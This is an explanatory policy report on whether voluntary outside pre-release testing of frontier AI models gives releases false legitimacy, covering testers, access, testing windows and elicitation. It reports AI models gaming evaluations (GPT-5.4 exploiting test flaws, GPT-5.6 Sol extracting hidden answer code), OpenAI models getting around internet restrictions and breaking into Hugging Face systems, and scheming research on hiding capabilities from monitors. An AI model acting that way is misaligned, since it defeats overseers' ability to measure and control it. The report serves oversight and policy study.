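# Whether voluntary pre-deployment testing gives false legitimacy to inadequately tested AI releases

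## Outside testing before release: who does it and how it became a demand

Pre-deployment testing is the testing of an AI model before its public release. The company that built the model does most of it. Since 2023, a few companies have also let outside organisations, including nonprofits and government institutes, examine some of their new models before release. Nearly all of this outside testing has been voluntary, and the companies have mostly set the terms. People who follow AI policy disagree about whether it makes releases safer or mainly makes them look safer.

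The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define them as models whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but by that measure it stopped being one long ago. Developers are the companies that train and release such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

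### What a test involves

Developers save versions of a frontier model, called checkpoints, during the months it takes to train. When Google let outside groups test Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, the groups worked on a checkpoint from February. The released version of a model may have had more training and different safeguards, so findings about a checkpoint may be only roughly true of it.

Much outside testing is for dangerous capabilities, meaning whether a model can do a particular harmful thing at all, such as talk an untrained person through growing a pathogen. A model that fails such a test may lack the ability, or the tester may have given it poor instructions and no tools. Testers therefore put a lot of work into elicitation, which means getting a model to show the full extent of an ability. They might give it a command line and let it attempt the same hacking exercise many times before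 they conclude that it can't do it. If safeguards make the model refuse dangerous requests, a biologist who questions it learns little about what it would tell someone who had found a way around the refusals. Some developers therefore lend testers a version without the refusals.

Testers can have two broad kinds of access to a model. The groups that tested Gemini 1.5 Pro had black-box access, meaning they could send the model text through a chat window or an API (a channel through which one program sends requests to another) and read its replies. White-box access also lets testers examine the model's internal workings, for example to look for signs in the network's activity that the model has detected that it is being tested.

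The public learns the results mostly through the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. GPT-4's system card, for example, briefly described an outside group's attempt to test whether the model could gather resources and copy itself.

In a system card, "external testing" can refer to very different amounts of work. OpenAI sorts its outside collaborations into independent evaluations of risk areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, reviews of the company's testing methods, and sessions in which subject experts probe the model. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, also counts cases where outsiders mainly lend a developer expertise or capacity that it lacks. According to a rough comparison from 2024, a typical expert spends about ten hours on open-ended probing, while a specialist organisation's set of dangerous-capability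 tests takes about ten thousand hours of work.

### Who the testers are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American nonprofit best known for measuring how much a model can accomplish alone on long tasks. In 2026, it began examining developers' systems for monitoring the AI agents they use internally.

Apollo Research, founded in 2023, tests AI models for scheming. Its paper *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines a scheming AI as one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend, for instance by hiding what it can do from the people who monitor it. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm.

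The other two are government bodies. Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and tries to break their safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does similar testing with an emphasis on national security. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which, as Christina Knight told Lawfare, grew out of the Biden administration's executive order on AI.

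Taxpayers fund the two government bodies, while METR and SecureBio rely largely on philanthropic grants. Apollo also started out on grants and now offers a monitoring product called Watcher as well. Grants keep testers from depending on developers for income, but Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had attacked some testers for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk. Developers sometimes pay testers directly, as Google did with the groups that tested Gemini 1.5 Pro. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which testers should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially.

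Even a tester with no financial tie to a developer may not be independent, because it still needs the developer's permission to see an unreleased model. "You have to stay on their good side," one interviewee says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). He attributes limited access and short testing windows (the time between first access and the date results are due) to that dependence.

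### One test from start to finish

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) partly records a test that the UK institute ran on an Anthropic model that year. The rough sequence below adds details from other cases.

1. The two sides agree on access. The developer controls this step. It chooses whom to invite and when, and a few recent laws aside, it could invite nobody. Brundage and colleagues describe the usual instrument as a bespoke contract whose terms the public rarely sees.
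2. The developer shares a checkpoint. This step is the developer's too, including the choice of version and whether any safeguards come off. Anthropic gave the UK institute an early snapshot and access through an API.
3. The tester runs its tests. Here the tester has the most freedom, since it designs or picks the tests. Anthropic used settings under which it kept no record of what outside testers typed or what the model replied. Without such a rule a developer could study the questions, or train on them by accident, and spoil the test for next time. The developer still runs the machines, and if the model goes offline the testing stops.
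4. The results go to the developer. The tester decides what to report, and the developer decides what to do about it. Outside testers sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings, which the company then tried to reproduce and compared with its own work on both the snapshots and the final version.
5. A passage about the test appears in the system card. The developer controls this step, as the card's author. Whether the tester can also publish its own account depends on the contract.
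6. The developer releases the model. It alone controls the decision and the date, and a tester with grave doubts has no power to hold the release back.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. Several of these researchers work for outside testers, so they have an interest in wider access but also know testing contracts first-hand.

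Some of the developers' control over testing has practical causes. Anthropic said its early work with METR required significant science and engineering support from Anthropic's side. One participant recalled that the difficulty was keeping the model running while Anthropic rebuilt its systems and the contacts at both organisations kept changing. An employee of another developer said one reason to keep the work in-house is that outsiders are slow and worse at elicitation than the developer's own staff. If that's true, a clean result from an outside tester deserves less weight than it seems to, and the remedy would be to give testers more time and support.

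No choice of checkpoint is perfect either. An early checkpoint leaves time to act on the findings but may differ from the released model, while a later one is closer to the product but leaves little time before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that until recently outsiders often got the final checkpoint shortly before release, and argues that some of the worst hazards may arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally.

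### From two pilots to a White House deadline

In the first half of 2023, a small group called ARC Evals, which later became METR, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI and Claude 2 for Anthropic before release. Those two pilots became the template for much of what people later asked of developers.

Governments took up the idea within months. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House to have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts. Eight more joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability, according to the White House fact sheet that Longterm Wiki reproduces. In November, around the AI Safety Summit in Britain, the press and the British government reported that developers had agreed to give the new UK institute access to models before release. It was never clear that developers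 had agreed to this. The summit's text on safety testing contained no specific commitments, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, later told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed a text under which they should consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate".

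That same month a new blog called AI Lab Watch, which tracked developers' safety practices, compared the promises with what developers had done. It found no sign that METR had received any special access since the two pilots of 2023, although many people in AI safety assumed that METR routinely saw models before release. The only recent case it found of a developer sharing a model with a specialist tester before release was Google DeepMind's with the UK institute, and it judged that sharing minimal. (The first version of the post missed the other outside groups that tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, and its author added them after a reader pointed them out.) A blogger working from public documents could have overlooked private arrangements. Still, the mistaken belief about METR was common among people who follow the field closely, and if they overestimated how much testing went on, newspaper readers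 probably did too.

The post called for developers to have outsiders test for dangerous capabilities before release, with deeper access than ordinary users get. It argued that outside tests can improve the developer's own risk assessment, and that they make the developer accountable to the public when testers are allowed to publish. It also asked developers either to switch off each safeguard during testing or to argue publicly that the safeguard would withstand a determined attacker. One reader suggested that once ten people at a developer can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it too. Someone from SecureBio replied that the organisation would like to test models for biological risk before release, and hoped the US government would require developers to allow it. The author doubted that developers would let an outside test block a release unless regulation forced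 them to.

Access grew from August 2024, when the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test major new models before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes testing pre-release checkpoints through an API as the standard form of outside evaluation by 2026. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days by national security agencies for models with strong cyber abilities. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The framework behind the order was confidential, and in September a group of advocates asked the president to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*,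 2026).

By then, OpenAI models had got around restrictions on their internet access during internal testing and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research pointed out that no test at release could have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed his company to embedded assessment, in which outside testers get access like an employee's to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues record more general support from Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

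At the end of that month six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight, all voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". Anthropic let in a METR team in October, and OpenAI signed with four testers in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's terms but argued that they fell short of what Altman had promised. In early December the accord's six signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that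 the agreement sets no date by which the auditors must finish.

In three and a half years, the developers went from two pilots to a joint promise with a set date. The content of the promise is less settled, because there is still no standard for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer. Krywko raised this point in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* within days of Amodei's pledge. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which stands to gain from the new arrangements, called them a good first step but warned that they "may not amount to much" if testers lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions.

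Critics worry that a respected tester's involvement leads people to trust a release more than a brief test of a checkpoint lent by the developer can justify, and that lawmakers who share this trust see less need to require anything better. Supporters hope that testers working on developers' terms will still find hazards the developers missed, and that their work will build the methods and expectations that can lead to a legal duty to test.

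## What false legitimacy means and how the argument runs

False legitimacy is trust in a release that comes from an outside tester's involvement but exceeds what the test supports. If customers or lawmakers would trust the release less after learning exactly what the tester did and found, the difference is false legitimacy.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) draws a similar distinction between warranted and unwarranted trust. It also argues that people always trust an AI model to do something in particular, and that any discussion of trust must specify what. Claims about outside testing should be equally specific. A clean biosecurity test supports some confidence about biosecurity but none about whether the model deceives its operators. A reader who takes the result as evidence that the model is safe in general overestimates what the test shows, even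 if it was a good test of biosecurity.

Because the gap depends on what people believe, a system card that correctly informs specialists can still mislead everyone else. Brundage and colleagues want to close the gap by labeling audits with one of four assurance levels, which would show readers how much confidence an audit supports. The levels range from audits that still rely heavily on what the company tells the auditors to audits that could rule out serious deception by the company. They judge that the best outside assessments of early 2026 reached only the lowest level and that the top two weren't yet feasible.

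### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that, before any testing, there is a 10% chance that a new model has a certain dangerous capability. If the model has the capability, a short test finds it 30% of the time and a deep test finds it 80% of the time. Neither test gives false alarms. These numbers are invented.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the capability. The short test catches 30 of them. The other 70 get a clean result, as do the 900 harmless models, so 70 of the 970 models with clean results are dangerous, or 7.2%. The deep test catches 80, so 20 of the 920 models with clean results are dangerous, or 2.2%. In general, if p is the chance before testing that a model has the capability, and s is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, the chance after a clean result is p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

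Suppose that release is acceptable if the chance is below 5%. A clean test result then meets that threshold only if the test was deep. A reader who learns that an outside organisation tested the model, and who mistakes a short test for a deep one, believes the chance is 2.2% and approves, when it is actually 7.2%. The false legitimacy is the difference of five percentage points between the reader's estimate and the true figure.

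The short test would still have exposed nearly a third of the dangerous models, and its clean result lowered the chance that the model was dangerous from 10% to 7.2%. But a test has to catch about 53% of dangerous models before a clean result lowers that chance to 5%, so even a fairly good test could leave it higher than that.

Several testers are better than one only if they miss different things. Three short tests whose misses were unrelated would reduce the chance that all three miss a given problem to 3.7%. But testers who work on the same checkpoint, in the same few days and with the same refusals switched on, will probably miss many of the same things. A system card that lists three such testers may therefore offer little more assurance than one that lists a single tester.

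The example also shows how false legitimacy differs from testing error. Of the 920 models that pass the deep test, 20 are dangerous. Someone who approves one of those 20, knowing that a model that passes has a 2.2% chance of being dangerous, has been unlucky but hasn't trusted the test too much. By contrast, misreading a short test means trusting it too much, even if the model turns out to be one of the 900 harmless ones. Whether an accident follows is therefore weak evidence of whether the trust was sound.

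### Washing and theater

Critics of outside testing have borrowed most of their vocabulary from older disputes. *Beware safety-washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on the term "greenwashing". Jay Westerveld coined that word for practices such as hotel notices that ask guests to reuse their towels to save the environment, when reuse also saves the hotel money on laundry.

In technology policy, the term "ethics-washing" came before "safety-washing". Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits "ethics-washing" to Chris Marsden, who used it at a Cambridge conference in May 2018. Wagner complained that companies and governments were treating ethics as the easy alternative to regulation. He describes a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team who stressed on a panel how ethically the company behaved, but blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6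 million people's health data without a legal basis.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, where 23 of the 52 members came from companies and four were philosophers. In slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) defined ethics-washing as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. In an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls the group's guidelines a compromise he isn't proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject.

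Metzinger's definition includes the delay of regulation. A definition of false legitimacy should not, because evidence has to settle whether voluntary testing makes binding rules less likely or weaker. This report calls that effect displacement.

The closest related term is "audit-washing", which the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses for inadequate audits that give false assurance, so that a company gets credit without doing the work. One of its examples comes from privacy regulation. US regulators often require companies that have violated people's privacy to obtain outside assessments of their privacy programmes. One assessment suggested that Google had complied perfectly during a period when several courts ruled against the company, in some cases suggesting that it had broken wiretapping law. Such assessments measure a firm against its own goals rather than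 an outside standard, which helps explain the discrepancy.

Safety-washing means presenting a product or company as safer than the evidence shows, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. Some writers use the word more narrowly. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, apply it to safety benchmarks and ask whether these measure progress in safety. *Safety Washing*, a 2026 paper, uses it to mean that current evaluation methods systematically overestimate models' safety, which can happen without anyone being dishonest. Leaving intent out of the definition is sensible because outsiders can rarely prove a motive, and the audience is left with the same false belief either way.

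A commenter on *Beware safety-washing* worried that people would use the term against anyone whose approach to AI safety they disliked. The commenter argued that anyone can check a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. The objection is fair when the dispute is over research priorities. It is weaker when a developer makes a claim about a particular test, because others can compare the claim with what the tester did if someone publishes the details.

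The term "security theater" comes from the security writer Bruce Schneier, who uses it for measures whose main purpose is to make people feel safer. His *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) describes a hospital that fastened radio tags to newborns' ankles to prevent abductions. The risk of abduction was about 1 in 375,000, and he thought the tags mainly served to reassure mothers. Feffer and Sinha (2024) brought the term into AI testing in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They reviewed recent cases of red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws, and concluded that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on security theater. *Fairness Audits as Theater* (ICLR Blogposts) makes a harsher charge against audits for bias, calling them "legitimation theater".

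Evaluation theater here means testing whose main effect is that people see it was done, because it could hardly have changed what anyone knows or does. A test that catches almost no dangerous models would be theater, but the short test in the example isn't, since it catches 30% of them.

Schneier argues that security theater can be useful when people feel less safe than they are, because a measure that only reassures them can bring their feelings closer to the facts. By the same reasoning, an empty test could do some good if the public greatly overestimated a model's danger. But while Schneier could look up how often strangers abduct babies, no comparable figures exist for a new frontier model, so nobody can say with much confidence that the public needs reassurance.

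False legitimacy exists only when someone believes too much. Safety-washing, which people do with claims, and theater, which is a property of a test, can both fail to convince anyone, and false legitimacy can arise without either. People can also believe too little. Bietti's *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) describes how the backlash against ethics-washing led critics to treat all moral philosophy as a façade. The equivalent here would be a reader who dismisses every outside test as public relations and still puts the chance at 10% after a clean deep test.

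### Hard cases

Suppose a tester publishes a careful account of a short test, including its limits, and newspapers report that experts have cleared the model. The release now has false legitimacy because readers trust it too much, even though neither the tester nor the developer misled anyone. If the developer then repeats the newspapers' claim in its advertising, that is also safety-washing.

Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* gives a reason to expect people to misread test results in both directions. Many results have the form "the model did x under conditions y". Readers who were already worried notice x, while others notice y and conclude that the tester asked for the bad behaviour. An honest report may therefore leave the first group too alarmed and the second too confident.

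Other releases come with a tester's name and no results. Suppose a developer reports in a system card only that an outside organisation ran a short test. If the developer would have held back any model that failed, readers can infer from the release that the result was clean, and the chance is 7.2%. If the developer would have released the model whatever the tester found, readers can infer nothing about the result, and the chance is still 10%. A reader who imagines a clean deep test would put the chance at 2.2%. Readers therefore need to know what the developer would have done after a failed test, which is harder to find out than what the tester did.

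A company that ignores the bad result of a thorough test poses a different problem. Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. Laura Murphy, a former American Civil Liberties Union official, led the audit. The 89-page final report, published in July 2020, described some of the company's decisions as "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, replied that the company would not make every change the auditors called for. The German Marshall Fund acknowledges the auditors' independence but still sees a risk of audit-washing.

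Anyone who saw the headlines about that audit had no reason to trust Facebook more. The audit could create false legitimacy only among people who credited Facebook for commissioning it and never heard the result. The larger failure was that the auditors couldn't make the company act, and a better-informed public alone would not have given them that power.

Some testers decline to judge whether a system is safe. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, says its evaluations are not comprehensive and that it doesn't aim to designate any system as "safe". *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, quotes that statement as an admission that testers can't establish safety. The essay also argues that people take the testers' silence about human extinction as a sign that nothing is urgent, though its evidence for this is the writer's own experience.

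A disclaimer like the institute's prevents false legitimacy only among people who see it. Leicht would rather evaluations ended in a plain recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to release without limits, though he doesn't insist that the tester give it. In the example, after a short test that found no problems, the right recommendation would be to hold the model back until someone had run a deeper test. That recommendation is more useful than silence, but a tester that depends on the developer for access might find it awkward to give.

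### The argument in four premises

The critics' case comes in pieces from many writers. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Outside tests before release are too short or too shallow to support much confidence that a model is safe.
2. Audiences infer more from a tester's involvement than the tests support.
3. Findings seldom change what developers release.
4. The misplaced trust weakens the pressure for binding rules.

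Voluntary testing gives false legitimacy to inadequately tested releases if the tests are weak and audiences are overconfident in them. Overconfident audiences believe more than a test supports, and when the test is weak, that error can change their decision. If a reader in the example treated a clean result from a deep test as if the test were perfect, their estimate would be 0% instead of 2.2%, but the decision would stay the same because both figures are below 5%.

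The argument doesn't need the premise about findings, because people can trust a test too much whether or not the developer acts on what the tester finds. The premise does strengthen the argument when testers' results stay private, because a release is then evidence of a clean result only if a bad result would have stopped the release.

The premise about binding rules supports a stronger conclusion, that voluntary testing leaves the public worse off. Even if testing gives false legitimacy to some releases, it could still do more good than harm because testers find hazards. To show otherwise, critics have to identify a harm that outweighs this benefit, and the largest one they suggest is weaker law.

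Each premise has some support even before looking at the record. Complaints about short testing windows support the premise that the tests are weak, as does the cost of testing. One tester told Axios that to test responsibly whether a model can exploit undisclosed software flaws, his team would have to buy them, and that a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) raises the same problem of internal use as Apollo Research. It contrasts AI models with cars and toys, which suit testing before sale because their main danger is to the buyer.

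*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that many arguments for a model's safety assume that if the model doesn't show a capability in testing, it probably can't do harm with it. This assumption lets a weak test support a strong claim. In the example, that means treating a 30% catch rate as if it were close to 100%.

*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that AI evaluations draw credibility from their resemblance to formal technical standards. In other fields, experts agree on a standard through a long consensus process, and evaluators then check products against it. AI evaluations lack an agreed standard, so a company can choose the ones that suit it, and the results sound like certification to policymakers.

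Such misreadings may last. In *The Feeling and Reality of Security*, Schneier observes that people's sense of security tends to match the facts when they have plenty of examples to learn from, as with burglar alarms and crime rates. Rare disasters provide few examples. If testers had missed a dangerous capability in several models, and nobody had yet misused it, readers would have seen nothing to correct their impression. This reasoning is not direct evidence of what audiences infer.

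Whether the premise about findings holds depends on what counts as a change. The ControlAI adviser reports knowing of no model that outside evaluations blocked or postponed, but Brundage and colleagues cite safety issues that the British and American government institutes found and developers addressed before release. Both can be right, because repairing a flaw surely changes a release even if it doesn't block or postpone it.

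The argument also has an internal tension. Leicht warns that people get used to ignoring test results when alarming ones keep appearing and every model is released anyway. If that happens, testers' names should become less reassuring too. A critic who holds both that findings rarely matter and that testers impress the public has to assume the public doesn't notice how rarely findings matter. This is possible, since the public mostly learns about tests from system cards and headlines.

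On binding rules, Abdu and Jacobs argue that companies use the similarity between evaluations and standards to oppose or delay regulation. Their example is Dario Amodei's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, in which he said that AI testing was in its infancy compared with testing for aircraft and cars, and asked for measurement funding. They read this as a case for delay, though the passage they quote doesn't ask for delay. Even on their reading, the example doesn't fit this premise well. Amodei was stressing how weak the tests were, so lawmakers he persuaded to wait would be doing so because they thought testing was immature, not because they trusted it too much.

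### Whether a weak test is better than none

The obvious reply to this argument is that some measurement is better than none. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim argues that policymakers who ignore imperfect evaluations will make decisions with no evidence, and that the first data point is the most valuable. He writes that even bad evaluations give some information, especially to people who understand what the evaluator measured.

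The example shows where he is right. For 1,000 models, with the same invented numbers:

| What happens | Models released | Dangerous models among them |
|---|---|---|
| No test, and every model goes out | 1,000 | 100 |
| Short test, and every model with a clean result goes out | 970 | 70 |
| Deep test, and every model with a clean result goes out | 920 | 20 |
| No test, and no model goes out | 0 | 0 |

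If the developer was going to release the models anyway and holds back those that fail, the short test prevents the release of 30 dangerous models. This benefit doesn't depend on what the public believes.

The reply fails for someone who can refuse a model, such as a hospital that accepts a risk of at most 5%. Without a test, the hospital estimates the risk at 10% and refuses. If the model passes a short test and the hospital interprets the result correctly, its estimate falls to 7.2% and it still refuses. If it mistakes the short test for a deep one, it accepts a model it should have refused, and it would have been better off with no test.

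Manheim writes in his essay that information has no value, in a formal sense, if it does not change what anyone does. A clean short test is worth something to the hospital only if it leads to a deeper one. If the developer ignores adverse findings, 100 dangerous models are released with or without a short test, and the test mainly affects what people believe. Manheim also does not defend every weak check. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) say that current approaches to auditing can be actively harmful and that industry-led audits lack credibility and undermine other efforts.

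Much therefore depends on whether development continues by default. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that developers should have to prove their work safe before they continue, and that testers reverse this burden by letting development go ahead until somebody demonstrates a danger. In the example, a developer with the burden of proof would need a clean deep test to get below 5%. One commenter replied that, where no law regulates AI, the burden already lies with the public, which has to persuade legislators to act. That seems right as a description of the law, so testers didn't create the default, though they may make it easier to accept.

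For most single releases today, then, the weak test is better than none, because few outsiders can stop the model from going out. The critics' argument is stronger over a longer period. Voluntary short tests might rule out a law requiring deep ones that would otherwise have some chance of passing. In that case, 70 dangerous models in every 1,000 go out with the short tests. Without them, 20 go out if the law passes and 100 if it doesn't. The expected number is the same with or without the short tests when the law's chance of passing is three in eight. If the chance is higher, the public would be better off without the short tests. If the short tests catch only 10% of dangerous models, the break-even chance drops to one in eight.

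The calculation changes completely if voluntary testing makes the law more likely, as its supporters hope. A campaign that asks for more outside testing but not for the law is in effect betting that they are right.

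## How much outside testers can learn in the time and access they get

The critics' first premise is that outside tests are too short or too shallow to support much confidence that a model is safe. The evidence on length is patchy because developers often don't publish how long a tester had. Most of the table below is based on *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that quotes a system card or a tester's report for each figure. miclchen had Claude Opus 4.6 collect the figures, then spot-checked and corrected them, and asked readers to consult the original documents before relying on any of them. The dates for GPT-5.5 come directly from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

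The last column compares each window with 20 business days, the minimum that Appendix 3.4 of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes as appropriate for most evaluations.

| Model | Date | Outside tester | Testing window | Share of 20 business days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 25% |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | about three weeks | 75% |
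| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK institute, Apollo | under a week | 25% at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days | about 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | about 30% |
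| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | METR | no length given | unknown |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | UK institute | no length given | unknown |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | UK institute | no access before release | 0% |

Both 8-day windows began on a Thursday, so they contained six working days if the testers counted calendar days.

The rows measure slightly different things. The GPT-4.5 row gives how long METR had access to the model (seven days), while the GPT-5 row gives how long METR worked on it (three weeks). For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported 15 days and METR reported three weeks, which agree if OpenAI counted working days. The UK institute got Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, and Anthropic, which released the model on the 29th, described this as "fairly short notice".

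GPT-5 comes closest to the benchmark. METR received the first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August. If METR kept its access until release, it had exactly 20 working days, but miclchen found no public record of whether it did.

The length of testing is harder to establish for the newest releases. METR (2026) describes its access to GPT-5.6 Sol in detail but doesn't mention how long it lasted. The UK institute's findings on Claude Opus 5, which appear word for word in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), don't include dates. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute had tested the previous model, Mythos 5, and Ticong found no explanation for the change.

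Unpublished testing windows may be longer. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave dates for SecureBio's work but not for that of the four other organisations that evaluated the model: CAISI, the UK institute, Apollo and the security company Irregular. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public record and found no developer that appeared to have given outside testers more than 20 business days, though they acknowledge that private arrangements may differ. But a developer that had allowed more time would have had good reason to mention it, and some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

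### What the 20-day benchmark rests on

AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, gives the same number, stating that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" to complete the stages of an evaluation of a substantially new system. The benchmark therefore seems to rest on experienced people's estimate of how long the work takes. Charnock and colleagues adopt it as a minimum without comparing what testers found in shorter and longer windows.

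The Code's figure is for "most" risks and methods, and AEF-1 is about substantially new systems, so a few days might be enough for a minor update to a model that testers already know well. A tester who gets 15% of the benchmark time probably learns more than 15% of what a full test would show, because the most obvious problems tend to turn up first.

A longer window has drawbacks too. Developers have to assign staff to support the testers and may have to delay a release, and testers who start earlier may work on a checkpoint that differs more from the released model.

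Still, 20 days is a modest demand for a new flagship model. A tester would need more than 400 people to fit the ten thousand hours of a specialist's dangerous-capability tests into three eight-hour days, and more than 60 to fit them into 20 such days. Testers with an ordinary-sized staff therefore have to do most of the work before the model arrives.

### What testers do with the time

Building tasks is the part of testing that is easiest to do in advance. This preparation falls short when a new model needs tasks that don't exist yet, because the old ones are too easy for it or it raises a new concern. Charnock and colleagues judge that in three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new methods, adapt existing ones or rerun failed tests, and can often find only obvious vulnerabilities.

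Some of the most informative tests fit into few, if any, of the windows in the table. Uplift studies, for example, measure whether people do a harmful task better with a model than with the tools they already have. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* calls such studies a strong sign of real-world risk, but they need human subjects and a lot of time, so they're hard to finish before a release.

Elicitation can take as much time as a tester can give it. The UK institute runs "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the institute improved models' performance on its ranges by up to 59% when it raised the limit for each attempt from 10 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) to 100 million. Performance was still rising at the higher limit.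 OpenAI recommends that testers present such a score as a lower bound on what the model can do. A tester with less time gets a weaker lower bound, and may not be able to make up for it by paying for more tokens. Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage caps.

Repeated runs matter because a model may show a dangerous ability only occasionally. In one attempt out of ten, GPT-5.5 completed one of the institute's ranges, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. If its true success rate is one in ten, a tester who makes a single attempt will miss the ability 90% of the time. The chance of missing it is 73% with three attempts and still 35% with ten.

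Small samples also make it hard to compare a model with its predecessor. On the institute's expert-level tasks, with five tries at each, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5%, plus or minus about 13 percentage points, and GPT-5.4 solved 71.4%, plus or minus about 20. The two ranges overlap.

Testers also have to read the transcripts, because a score can be too high or too low. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human would need for a task that the model can complete half the time. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. People then reviewed the runs and found that the model had sometimes exploited flaws in the test instead of doing the task. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI.

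Sometimes testers find a problem they can't resolve. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, the time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the time horizon was above 270 hours, far outside the range where METR trusts its tasks. When it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours.

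METR doesn't consider any of the three measurements robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, but it based this on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. METR didn't blame a short testing period, but replacing tasks that a model can cheat on is slow, and testers are unlikely to manage it between first access and launch.

### What deeper access adds

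Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels, called AL1, AL2 and AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

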